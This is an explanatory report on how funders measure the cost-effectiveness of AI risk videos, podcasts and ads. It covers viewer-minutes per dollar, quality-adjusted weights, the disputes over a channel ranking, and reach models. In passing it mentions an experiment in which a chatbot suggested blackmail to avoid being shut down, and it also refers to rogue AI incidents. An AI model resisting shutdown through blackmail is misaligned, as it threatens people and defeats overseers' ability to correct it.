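# Measuring the effect of AI risk videos, podcasts and short clips per unit of exposure

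## What AI risk media is and what a measurement has to capture

AI risk media are videos, podcasts, short clips and advertisements that warn the public about dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. These dangers range from lost jobs and harm to children to the possibility that AI systems more capable than any human escape human control and cause human extinction. Nonprofits, advocacy groups and individual creators make this material, and charities and wealthy donors fund much of it. Funders mostly compare projects by views and watch time, because platforms provide both immediately and for free. These figures measure exposure, meaning a person's contact with a piece of media, however brief. They do not measure whether anyone understood the message, believed it or acted on it.

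AI risk media is a young genre. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, reprinted from the Washington Post in April 2026, reports that donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on nonprofits and on persuading elite institutions. They turned to mass audiences only recently.

### The kinds of media

Long videos mostly run on YouTube. In 2025 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers tackling pressing global problems, started a channel called AI in Context. Its first long film retold *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, with human extinction as one possible ending. Chana and Floyd, who launched the channel, chose a story because they expected strangers to watch one before they would trust an argument. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, has since switched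 from industry news to stories about how superhuman AI might take over.

Podcasts run longer. The Dwarkesh Podcast features in-depth interviews with leading figures in AI, and Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, held it up as a model for new creators. It is a borderline case of AI risk media because the interviews cover many subjects besides risk. Short clips appear on TikTok, Instagram and similar feeds. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks about AI mainly through work and jobs, and her audience is about 70% women.

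In a sponsored post, an advocacy group pays an established creator to make a video for the creator's existing audience. ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow, which drew 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total.

A group that runs paid advertisements buys its audience. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, began running an ad called "Hands", about the dignity of human work. A newer example is *Do not accept*, a film and website about the idea that AI companies are deciding the public's future without its consent. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a forum comment from November, attributes the campaign to the Machine Intelligence Research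 Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, and mentions plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertising in New York. AI companies advertise on the subject too. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a July commercial by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, about asking the "hard questions".

### Who pays, and how much

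The creator fellowship in the April report is the Frame Fellowship, which brought content creators to San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026. A fundraising page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists Manifund, Mox and a group called Explainable as the presenters. According to the listing for *The Frame Fellowship*, the organisers covered flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources. In return, 60% of what each fellow published during the programme had to be about AI's impact on society.

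*The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) gives the co-founder's own tally of 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, over 260 pieces of content and an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 views per piece. Views varied widely, and one fellow's average rose from 20,000 to 200,000 per video. Singh gives no total budget, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per view. *Meet the Fellows Frame Fellowship Cohort 2.0* lists 14 creators in the second cohort, a ten-week programme from 7 September to 15 November.

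FLI pays creators as well. Its digital media accelerator has funded 30 projects, and the application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. FLI also runs an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that it "could spend up to $8 million", though some coverage treated that ceiling as the campaign's actual size. The accelerator would need more than six years to spend that much at its planned budget. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, initially spending six or seven figures in each state. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) put the North Carolina share at $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online ads.

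Groups with industry money pay for opposing messages. The largest is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may take unlimited donations) that opposes regulations it sees as constraints on AI innovation. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the super PAC's network had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants AI safety regulation, received $40 million from Anthropic.

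These totals are a poor guide to how much argument about AI the public has heard. Koltai puts Leading the Future's disbursements at about $52 million, but $40 million of that went to two sister committees. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put actual spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. Many of the resulting election ads, on both sides, don't mention AI and praise or attack a candidate on other grounds.

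Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, is closer to a direct counterpart of the risk campaigns because it runs advertisements on AI policy. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported in August that the group had about $50 million in cash and would spend millions on advertising and outreach in favour of data centres. Some of the opposing material is harder to spot. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by the industry critic The Midas Project, concluded that a marketing firm had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to share mostly pro-industry articles. The firm's terms tie payment to clicks, sign-ups and similar responses rather than to views.

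### From a dollar to an outcome

Several links separate a funder's dollar from anything the funder cares about. The dollar buys production or promotion, which yields plays. Each play lasts some number of minutes. Behind the plays stands a smaller number of different people, and only some of them remember the message a week later. Some of those come to believe something new, some of the believers act, and a few of the acts help to bring about a law, a company's decision or somebody's career in AI safety. A large number at one link can shrink to very little at the next, as two invented videos show:

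- Short clip: 1,000,000 plays × 6 seconds = 100,000 minutes watched.
- Long video: 50,000 plays × 12 minutes = 600,000 minutes watched.

The clip has twenty times as many plays as the long video but only a sixth as many minutes watched. Minutes watched can also be misleading. If 45,000 of the long video's plays come from people who already accept its argument, most of its 600,000 minutes of viewing could not have changed anyone's mind.

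A video's play count can also change without any change to the video itself. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper. It then reached ten million views.

The best-documented example of this chain comes from the industry's side. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to track ads that Build American AI used to collect contact details. By early March 2026 the ads had 10 to 12 million views and had cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about five cents a view. The group claimed at least 500,000 supporters. If all of them came through the ads, roughly one view in 20 to 24 led to a sign-up, and each sign-up cost a little over a dollar.

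The chain looks strong up to this point but weaker at belief, because a person could sign up without sharing the group's position. Some of the ads presented Build American AI as a champion of national AI rules, while its template letter to legislators calls for clearing away "unnecessary regulations". Transformer found it hard to say how many of the supporters, if any, were strongly committed. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". In Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), the group said that its supporters were calling congressional offices and sending letters.

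The list may still have been worth the money. Transformer compares it with Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Few of the group's members became effective organisers, yet politicians found the size of its membership hard to dismiss. A campaign can apparently influence policy even when its supporters have very little conviction, so a survey of beliefs would miss part of its effect.

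Singh draws the opposite lesson from the Frame Fellowship: "Optimize for inputs, not outcomes", because outcomes follow inputs. This is reasonable advice for a new creator, who controls how many videos they make and how quickly they get feedback. But it assumes that inputs lead to outcomes, which a funder needs to check.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A view is one play, counted by each platform's own rule. One person who watches four times can add four views. Watch time is the total time played, and a viewer-minute is one minute played to one viewer. Unique reach is the number of people exposed at least once. Frequency is the average number of exposures per person reached.

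Suppose 400,000 of a state's one million adults see an advertisement an average of five times each. Its reach is 40% and its frequency is 5. Advertisers multiply the two to get gross rating points (GRPs), here 40 × 5 = 200. A campaign that reaches 80% of adults an average of 2.5 times also scores 200, as does one that reaches 10% of them an average of 20 times. GRPs measure the dose for the population as a whole, but not how evenly it was spread.

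An attitude is what a person believes, fears or supports, and researchers usually measure it with a survey question. Attitude change is the difference between answers to the same question with and without exposure. The result depends on which question they ask, since FLI's "Hands" could raise support for regulation without changing any viewer's opinion about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Contact with a message also does not guarantee that a person will agree with it. Green, who took ControlAI's sponsorship, told the Post that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

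The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the media. If support for AI regulation rises from 60% to 68% among a video's viewers over one month, and from 60% to 65% among similar people who never saw it, the video's effect is 3 points, because the other 5 would have happened anyway. The change to subtract is large in 2026. Hashim and Irwin describe a public backlash after the rogue AI incidents of the preceding months, which viewers could follow in the news without any campaign.

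Those 3 points are percentage points, the simplest way to state an effect on a yes-or-no question. For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the change in the average by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. If people rate their worry from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and a video raises the average by 5, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations.

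For a yes-or-no question, the conversion between percentage points and standard deviations depends on the share of people who answer yes. If that share is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). When half the public already agrees, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a rise of 3 points equals 0.06 standard deviations. When only 5% agree, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the same rise equals about 0.14 standard deviations.

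### Candidate units and the aims behind a video

Funders could judge a video by its viewer-minutes, its unique reach or the attitude change it causes. Viewer-minutes have already influenced funding. Mox justified its plan for a creator fellowship with an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, and according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos prompted the idea behind Frame. The quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM) refines the measure by weighting each minute for audience and message. Unique reach counts each person once, whether a newcomer or a devoted fan, and ignores how long they watched. Attitude change is closest to what funders want, but no platform reports it, so measuring it requires a survey with a comparison group.

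The right choice depends partly on what the makers want. Some want to introduce the topic, such as Chana and Floyd, who hoped viewers would learn that superintelligence is plausible, may come soon, could shape the coming decades and is not on track to go well. For that purpose, ten minutes with a newcomer are worth more than another hour with a subscriber, and a few survey questions could show whether viewers understood these ideas.

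Other makers want to prompt action. Michael Trazzi, a Frame fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That is a respectable turnout for a protest, though it would be a negligible audience for a video.

Other material informs or recruits specialists. Trazzi's video on SB-1047, a California AI safety bill, is a required resource in a policy course at the University of California, Berkeley, and one member of Frame's second cohort joined to widen the pool of applicants to MATS, a research training programme. Such work will nearly always rank last by reach, regardless of its effect on the few people it is meant for.

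It can also be unclear which aim a single film serves. rcc argues that *Do not accept* never defines superintelligence, gives no reason why it would threaten anyone, and leaves the full argument to a website that an unconvinced viewer has little reason to visit. On that view, a cinema run would reach many people but hardly change their attitudes. Caleb Biddulph replied that the film seemed fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. A reminder might be enough to get those people to act. Neither commenter offers data, and ticket sales would be consistent with both views.

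## Viewer-minutes per dollar: how the calculation works

Disputes about films like *Do not accept* usually rely on impressions, because creators seldom publish what they spent or how long people watched. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen collected costs and viewing figures for about ten channels for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which ranks the channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. They followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can put in their own assumptions.

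Chen works on Manifund's grantmaking and Abramovitch makes grants through it, so they were not outsiders. At least one creator in the ranking, Michael Trazzi, held a Manifund grant. Together, their work on the project amounted to about a quarter of one full-time job. Chen and Abramovitch published early and took corrections in public, so much of the best evidence is in the comments.

### The formula and its inputs

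The calculation multiplies six numbers and divides by a seventh:

QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes people actually watched. The other three are judgements:

- **Qa, the audience.** A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1. Influence, money or being at a turning point in a career raises the number. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but would go as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president.
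- **Qf, the fidelity of the message.** This covers how important the message is and how well it gets across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. An evaluator who would trade one minute of Miles for two minutes of another video gives that video 0.5.
- **Qm, the alignment of the message.** This runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants viewers to switch careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, gives the second message 0.5. A video urging faster AI development could get −1, and its minutes would then count against it.

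The terms are multiplied, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. Doubling the audience weight has the same effect as doubling the viewing time.

A script collected views and video lengths from YouTube. Only a channel's owner can see what share of a video people watch, so Abramovitch used creators' own data where they sent it and otherwise assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators. One commenter, William Kiely, applied this default to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence. At 9 minutes per view, the film's 507,000 views come to about 4.6 million viewer-minutes. Kiely used the film's $20,000 prize as a stand-in for its cost and got 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weights.

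Costs include unpaid work, valued at what the creator could have earned for it. Drew Spartz had spent $100,000 and about a year of his own time on his channel Species, so Abramovitch and Chen entered a cost of $200,000. Without this rule, creators could improve their scores by not drawing a salary. For Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, Abramovitch and Chen added up the known grants and allowed another 10% for any they had missed, which brought the total to about $3.5 million. The channel then told them the true figure was nearly $4.4 million.

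They subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs. For The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, they put two years of costs at $750,000 and revenue at $500,000. This left a net cost of $250,000, which tripled the minutes per dollar. Subtracting income suits a donor who only has to cover the shortfall, but it is a poor guide to how efficiently a show turns resources into viewing. The score rises without limit as revenue approaches cost, and a profitable show has no meaningful score. Abramovitch conceded that the podcast "somewhat breaks my formulas".

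### What 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar compares with

Good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 weighted hours. The best results came from creators who earned money from their work and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Abramovitch and Chen set the range against three other ways to buy attention:

- Paying people the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to sit and watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.
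- Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about three cents for a view of 15 seconds, which comes to 8 minutes per dollar.
- A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, again about 8 minutes per dollar. With an audience weight of 3 for a mostly American public, that becomes 24 QAVM.

None of the figures for the three alternatives includes the cost of making the video, which makes the alternatives look better than they are. But the comparison also favors the channels, because their figure of 150 to 300 is weighted and those for the first two alternatives are not. Mox's estimate of 120 unweighted minutes per dollar is a fairer comparison, and it is still 15 times what YouTube promotion buys.

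The Super Bowl audience's weight of 3 also looks low by Abramovitch's own reasoning. When a commenter questioned the high weight for Miles's audience, Abramovitch replied that US output per person is about seven times the world average, so an average American might have a weight of 7. At that weight, the Super Bowl advertisement delivers more than 50 QAVM per dollar, and the channels' lead over it shrinks from 6 to 12 times down to 3 to 6 times.

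Chen also thought that using a random human as the baseline of 1 might inflate every score, and that a random American or a random video watcher might be a better reference. He trusted the order of the channels more than any claim about what one QAVM is worth.

Traditional media may do as well as video. Otto, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mostly through newspapers and magazines, calculated 254 unweighted minutes per dollar for its work. He assumed readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. He based readership mostly on circulation figures, which he thought might be somewhat high.

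### Two films from raw data

80,000 Hours has published enough about its *AI 2027* film and the next film on its channel, AI in Context, for anyone to repeat the calculation. The second film covered the episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger, the channel's co-founder, reports the costs and viewing figures below in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The last two rows come from dividing those figures.

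| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Minutes per view | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

For the first film, 1.4 million hours is 84 million minutes. Dividing that total by 8.9 million views gives 9.4 minutes per view, and dividing it by $160,000 gives 525 minutes per dollar. The average view of the second film was about as long, so nearly all of the gap between 525 and 144 minutes per dollar comes from the number of views.

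The published figures for these films do not fully agree. Using numbers from Floyd, Abramovitch and Chen put the first film's cost at $126,000, with $50,750 in direct spending and about $75,200 in staff time. Messinger's total is $34,000 higher, with the same direct costs. Spread over 450 hours, the staff costs come to about $167 an hour in the lower total and $244 in Messinger's. At the lower total, the film returned 667 minutes per dollar.

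The second film has a larger discrepancy. Messinger gives its cost per watch hour as $0.39, but $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. She also reports that viewers watched 35% of it on average, and a commenter put that at about 13.5 minutes. If 2.7 million views lasted 13.5 minutes each, people watched for about 608,000 hours, nearly half as much again as the 419,000 in the table. The film would then have returned 209 minutes per dollar. The first film passes the same check, with the commenter's 10 minutes per view close to the 9.4 above. (Messinger's table also dates its view counts to December 2024, before either film existed. She meant 2025.)

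Both totals leave out the cost of the newsletter list that 80,000 Hours had spent years building. It used the newsletter to announce the first film to 500,000 people. A new creator with $160,000 could not have bought the same initial audience, although Messinger notes that the click-through rate rose after the first wave of viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter.

The date of the calculation matters as much as any of these corrections. In September 2025 the spreadsheet listed the channel at 36 views per dollar, or about 4.5 million views for $126,000. Three months later the film had almost twice as many views, so its score had nearly doubled with no further spending. The second film's views have continued to grow, but more slowly, and had passed three million by March 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

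A funder also has to decide before knowing how many views a film will get. 80,000 Hours had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Even 50,000 views, at 9.4 minutes per view, would have yielded only about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, fewer than paying strangers to watch would yield. The film turned out to be one of the best on the list by this measure.

This makes it risky to base the next grant on a ranking of past successes. Messinger warned before the second film came out that people should expect regression to the mean, and the film returned about a quarter as many minutes per dollar as the first. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested a statistical correction that would pull the estimate for a channel with only one or two videos towards the average. Jamie Harris pointed out that anyone judging AI safety video as a whole must also count the channels that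 started and collapsed, which a list of known creators leaves out.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates, objected from the other side. His show scored badly, but he thought most of its value lay in the chance that it would grow exponentially. Abramovitch replied that every creator would argue for their own future growth, so the fairest approach was to measure what had already happened, make small grants and expand the ones that worked. He also acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a funder needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve.

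### How small corrections reorder the list

Dickens suspected that impact rises much more slowly than minutes watched, so he also ranked the channels by views per dollar. He then divided each measure by its average across the channels and combined the two with a geometric mean (the square root of their product). The middle column below is derived from another of his rankings, which used a simple average of the two.

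| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar (average = 1) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 2.4 | 1.52 |
| FLI podcast | 35 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
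| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's TikTok clips rank first by views per dollar, with six times as many as the runner-up, but last by minutes and fifth by the geometric mean. The other rankings change much less, with AI in Context and Species near the top on every measure and Rational Animations and Doom Debates near the bottom. The choice of unit therefore matters most for short clips. Jeff Kaufman made this point, writing that the low score for short-form video "falls pretty directly out of the metric you chose". Abramovitch replied that he was making only a weak claim in favour of videos of 5 to 30 minutes, because the sample was too small for a stronger one. He believed that value rises a little more slowly than minutes, but not by enough to undermine the calculation.

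The table uses the original data, but Trazzi disputed his entry the day after publication. He wrote that his TikTok minutes were too low by an order of magnitude and that the cost was $8,000, not $24,000, because he had worked only four weeks on his grant at $2,000 a week. With both changes, his score rose from 18 to 389 per dollar.

Trazzi called these figures QAVM, but they make sense only as unweighted minutes. At a cost of $8,000, 389 minutes per dollar comes to 3.1 million minutes. The original data has roughly 5.2 million views, so the average view lasted 36 seconds, which is plausible because six of his ten most successful clips run longer than a minute. If the 389 already included the 0.1 weight that Abramovitch gave the account, the average view would have lasted about six minutes, longer than any of those ten clips.

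Abramovitch refused the change to the cost. Trazzi had been posting about once a day for 13 weeks, so the rule for unpaid time put the cost at $26,000. Dividing Trazzi's viewer-minutes by that cost gives 120 per dollar, around the middle of the list. Trazzi's own cost gives 389, which would beat the roughly 340 that AI in Context had at the time and put the clips first by minutes as well as views. The weights widen the gap, because Abramovitch's weight of 0.1 reduces 120 to 12 QAVM per dollar, while Trazzi, who thought the clips deserved a weight of 1, would keep 389. The two scores differ by a factor of 32, even though they use the same viewing data.

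The spreadsheet listed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast at 17 million views for $500,000. Trazzi found that this was the total for FLI's whole channel, including about 12 million views for three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast episodes had about 1 million. If the $500,000 paid for the podcast alone, its views per dollar fall from 35 to 2, and it drops from near the top of the views ranking to second from last. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel. He said the numbers had a wide margin of error and that he was waiting for FLI to reply.

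The calculation assumes by default that people watch 33% of a video or podcast. Trazzi's statistics showed that people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. At 12%, the default overstates a podcast's viewer-minutes almost threefold. Dickens expected it to understate the minutes for short clips, since people finish more of them. The default is close for long films, for which 80,000 Hours reported 29% and 35%. Abramovitch had started to estimate the share by length, but stopped because creators were sending him real data. That was sensible, but the error remained in the estimates for creators who didn't send any.

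The estimate for Robert Miles assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, and 31.6 million minutes of viewing. Miles replied that his grants came to only about $300,000 and that YouTube showed 46.4 million minutes on his channel. The estimate also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a larger computing channel, which added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. On his figures, the total was 143.7 million minutes, or 121.2 million without his earliest videos, which no grant had paid for. He concluded that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

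Some of that factor is doubtful. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up while he funded himself, the same rule that lowered Trazzi's score. Another commenter noted that Miles had used part of his grants for projects other than videos, which would lower the cost of the videos further. And if the Computerphile minutes count, Computerphile's spending on those videos should count too, but nobody added it. The safest correction is to the minutes from Miles's own channel, which raises his score by less than half.

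**Paid views.** Trazzi also suspected that some podcasts bought part of their audience, citing an episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes. Its like-to-view ratio was 0.25%, compared with about 4% and 5.7% for the two 80,000 Hours films. Abramovitch didn't mind paid views, because the calculation already includes advertising costs. That reasoning holds only if a viewer gained through advertising is worth as much as one who chose the video. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would be "pretty shocked" if that were so. Chen agreed that paid advertisements reach less engaged people by default, though they might still be suitable for reaching newcomers. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), its marketing team cut spending on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

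### What an audience is worth

Better data could settle most of those disputes, but not the ones about weights. The product of the three weights was 12 for Miles, 0.2 for Trazzi's YouTube channel The Inside View and 0.1 for his TikTok account, so one minute of Miles's videos counted as much as two hours of Trazzi's TikTok clips.

Audience quality can explain at most a factor of six in this difference, although Abramovitch said it accounted for most of it. He gave every channel an audience weight of at least 2, and he gave Miles 12. The remaining factor of 20 has to come from fidelity and alignment. He based those weights on his impressions after watching a great deal of AI safety video, and he felt that clips cut from other people's podcasts conveyed a message poorly.

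The weight of 12 for Miles came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi attributed the result mainly to Miles having started early and appeared on camera. Abramovitch thought the weight should, if anything, be far higher.

The poll is good evidence that Miles influenced some people who now work in the field. It is much weaker evidence about his average viewer, because the respondents already knew the genre well enough to have favourites. Abramovitch was surprised that Miles's view counts didn't match his fame. Part of the reason is that the estimate left out his Computerphile videos, which account for most of the minutes people spent watching him. Anyone who adds those minutes should probably lower the weight to avoid counting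 the same influence twice.

The poll was also one reason the Dwarkesh Podcast was left out of the ranking. Chen wanted to include it for its influential audience, but nobody Abramovitch asked had named its host, Dwarkesh Patel, and Abramovitch thought few of the episodes counted as AI safety. Harris noted that the formula already had weights for such cases, so they could have included the show and given it a lower weight.

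Spartz proposed advertising rates as a more objective measure of an audience. Long YouTube videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube's own advertising, and a sponsor usually pays 5 to 10 times that. Short-form views earn 10 to 100 times less than long-form views. Spartz concluded that short-form creators have little influence over their audience, so he avoids the format.

His figures are prices per view, but the audience weight applies to each minute. A view of an 80,000 Hours film lasts about 16 times as long as a view of one of Trazzi's clips. If a view of the clip earns a tenth as much as a view of the film, each minute of the clip is worth about 1.6 times as much to advertisers as a minute of the film. If it earns a hundredth as much, each minute is worth about a sixth as much. The pessimistic figure, a hundredth, matches the sixfold gap in audience weight between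 Miles and a TikTok account, and the optimistic figure, a tenth, removes the gap. Spartz's own long videos earned about $4 per thousand views at 10 minutes and $7 at 40 minutes, so the price per minute fell with length.

Trazzi used the same measure to defend The Inside View. Advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand plays with ads, which put the channel near the top few percent in Britain and the United States, according to one website's figures. He argued for an audience weight of 6 and a total weight of 2.7, more than 13 times the 0.2 that Abramovitch had given the channel. Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable for a niche channel whose viewers were probably already interested in AI safety. But Trazzi's $14.80 is what advertisers paid for plays with ads, while Spartz's $4 and $7 are what he earned across all views, so the difference doesn't show that one audience is worth more.

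A more basic limit of advertising rates is that they reflect what viewers are likely to buy, and a student about to choose a career may buy very little. Abramovitch had considered these rates, and described the audience weight as comparable to them but not directly tracking them. He accepted that they are informative for someone like Patel, who can charge sponsors a great deal because his audience is wealthy and talented.

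Trazzi's attempt to score his TikTok account shows how easily such weights change. He chose an audience weight of 3, pointing out that 88% of his audience there was over 25 and a third lived in the United States. He first gave the clips a fidelity of 0.9. In the comments, Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve that, since most people scroll past. Trazzi then noticed that Abramovitch had given The Cognitive Revolution only 0.5, and cut his own figure to 0.45, which halved the account's score. Abramovitch's reply to complaints about weights was that people should copy the spreadsheet and enter their own. That is fair for a donor with settled views, but two donors who value different audiences can't use the ranking to settle their disagreement.

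### Attempts to repair the measure

A commenter called lilly compared using QAVM to counting the bed nets a malaria charity hands out instead of the cases it prevents. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, took a similar view. He kept the three weights but replaced minutes with views multiplied by the share of views that lead to an action, such as an email to a representative. He also added two weights, one for filling a neglected gap and one for originality. To illustrate originality, he described a viewer who sees five videos about *AI 2027* and then *Writing Doom*. He expected *Writing Doom* to change the viewer's mind more than the average of the other five. A creator can measure the action rate, but the two new weights are as subjective as the old ones, and multiplying five judgements leaves more room for error than multiplying three.

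Another proposal was to measure the weights rather than add more. An economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for $14,800 on Manifund to run eight ten-person watch parties, with 90 minutes of AI safety videos at each. The student would observe what participants understood and whether they wanted to learn more, and compare this with YouTube statistics such as click-through rates and repeat views. Three paid raters would score transcripts and comments for about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring rules.

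Such a study could have provided better evidence for the fidelity weight by testing whether people understand what they watch. It could have provided little evidence for the audience weight, because 80 paid participants on one campus do not resemble the people a video reaches on its own. The student had raised no money in the year before the application, and the project's page still showed no results in February 2026.

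## Counting people instead of plays

Even if funders agreed on every weight, they would not know how many people had done the watching. A total number of views is the product of two quantities:

views = unique reach × frequency

One million views can mean one million people who each watched once, or 50,000 people who each watched 20 times. Both audiences produce the same number of gross rating points. If only the first viewing changed minds, the views would change 20 times as many minds in the larger audience. An organiser who needs a few hundred people at a protest might still prefer the 50,000 who watched repeatedly.

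### Overlap between channels

A funder who adds up the audiences of several channels will count some people more than once. Suppose one channel reaches 300,000 people, another reaches 200,000, and 120,000 people watch both:

combined reach = 300,000 + 200,000 − 120,000 = 380,000

A third channel in the example has 100,000 viewers. Of these, 60,000 also watch the first channel, 50,000 also watch the second, and 40,000 watch all three. Subtracting the 60,000 and the 50,000 removes those 40,000 people twice, so we add them back once. The third channel therefore adds 100,000 − 60,000 − 50,000 + 40,000 = 30,000 new people. The three audiences sum to 600,000 but include only 410,000 different people.

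AI risk channels share more viewers than they would by chance. In a country of 200 million adults, a channel with 300,000 viewers reaches 0.15% of the population, so by chance only about 300 of another channel's 200,000 viewers would also watch it, too few to matter much. But in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi wrote that people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. He based this on conversations with viewers, not data, but it fits his own viewing. He heard the *AI 2027* forecasters on the Dwarkesh Podcast, then watched Spartz's video about the forecast, then the 80,000 Hours film, so adding up the three audiences counts him three times.

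### Why a few people do most of the watching

People differ in how much a subject interests them and how much time they have. Recommendations probably widen the resulting gap in how much they watch. According to YouTube's *Understand new, casual, & regular viewers*, people who regularly return to a channel are more likely to get recommendations for more of its videos.

Audience researchers often describe such viewing with the negative binomial distribution. It assumes that each person watches at random moments but has a steady average rate, so that one person's count of views follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events. It also assumes that these rates vary across the population along a gamma distribution, a curve that can put most people near zero and a few far above it. A number k sets how equal the rates are, and a small k means that a few people do most of the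 watching. If m is the average number of views per person, including people who watch nothing, then:

share of population reached = 1 − (1 + m/k)^(−k)

The table applies this to one million views in a population of one million, so m = 1.

| k | People reached | Views per person reached |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (everyone has the same rate) | 632,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 213,000 | 4.7 |
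| 0.0115 | 50,000 | 20 |

Even if everyone has the same viewing rate, chance leaves more than a third of the population with no views. When k is 1, 250,000 people watch once, 125,000 watch twice, and another 125,000 watch three or more times and account for half of all views. When k is 0.1, about 28,000 people watch ten or more times and account for 47% of all views.

The model also forecasts how reach grows with views, which matters to funders. If k stays at 0.1 and views double to two million, reach rises only from 213,000 to about 262,000, because most of the second million views go to people who were already watching. The model assumes steady viewing rates, so a film that YouTube suddenly recommends to strangers can reach many more people than it predicts. Anyone who knows both a channel's views and its unique viewers can solve the formula for k, but the public figures for AI risk channels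 are mostly views.

### What adds one to the count

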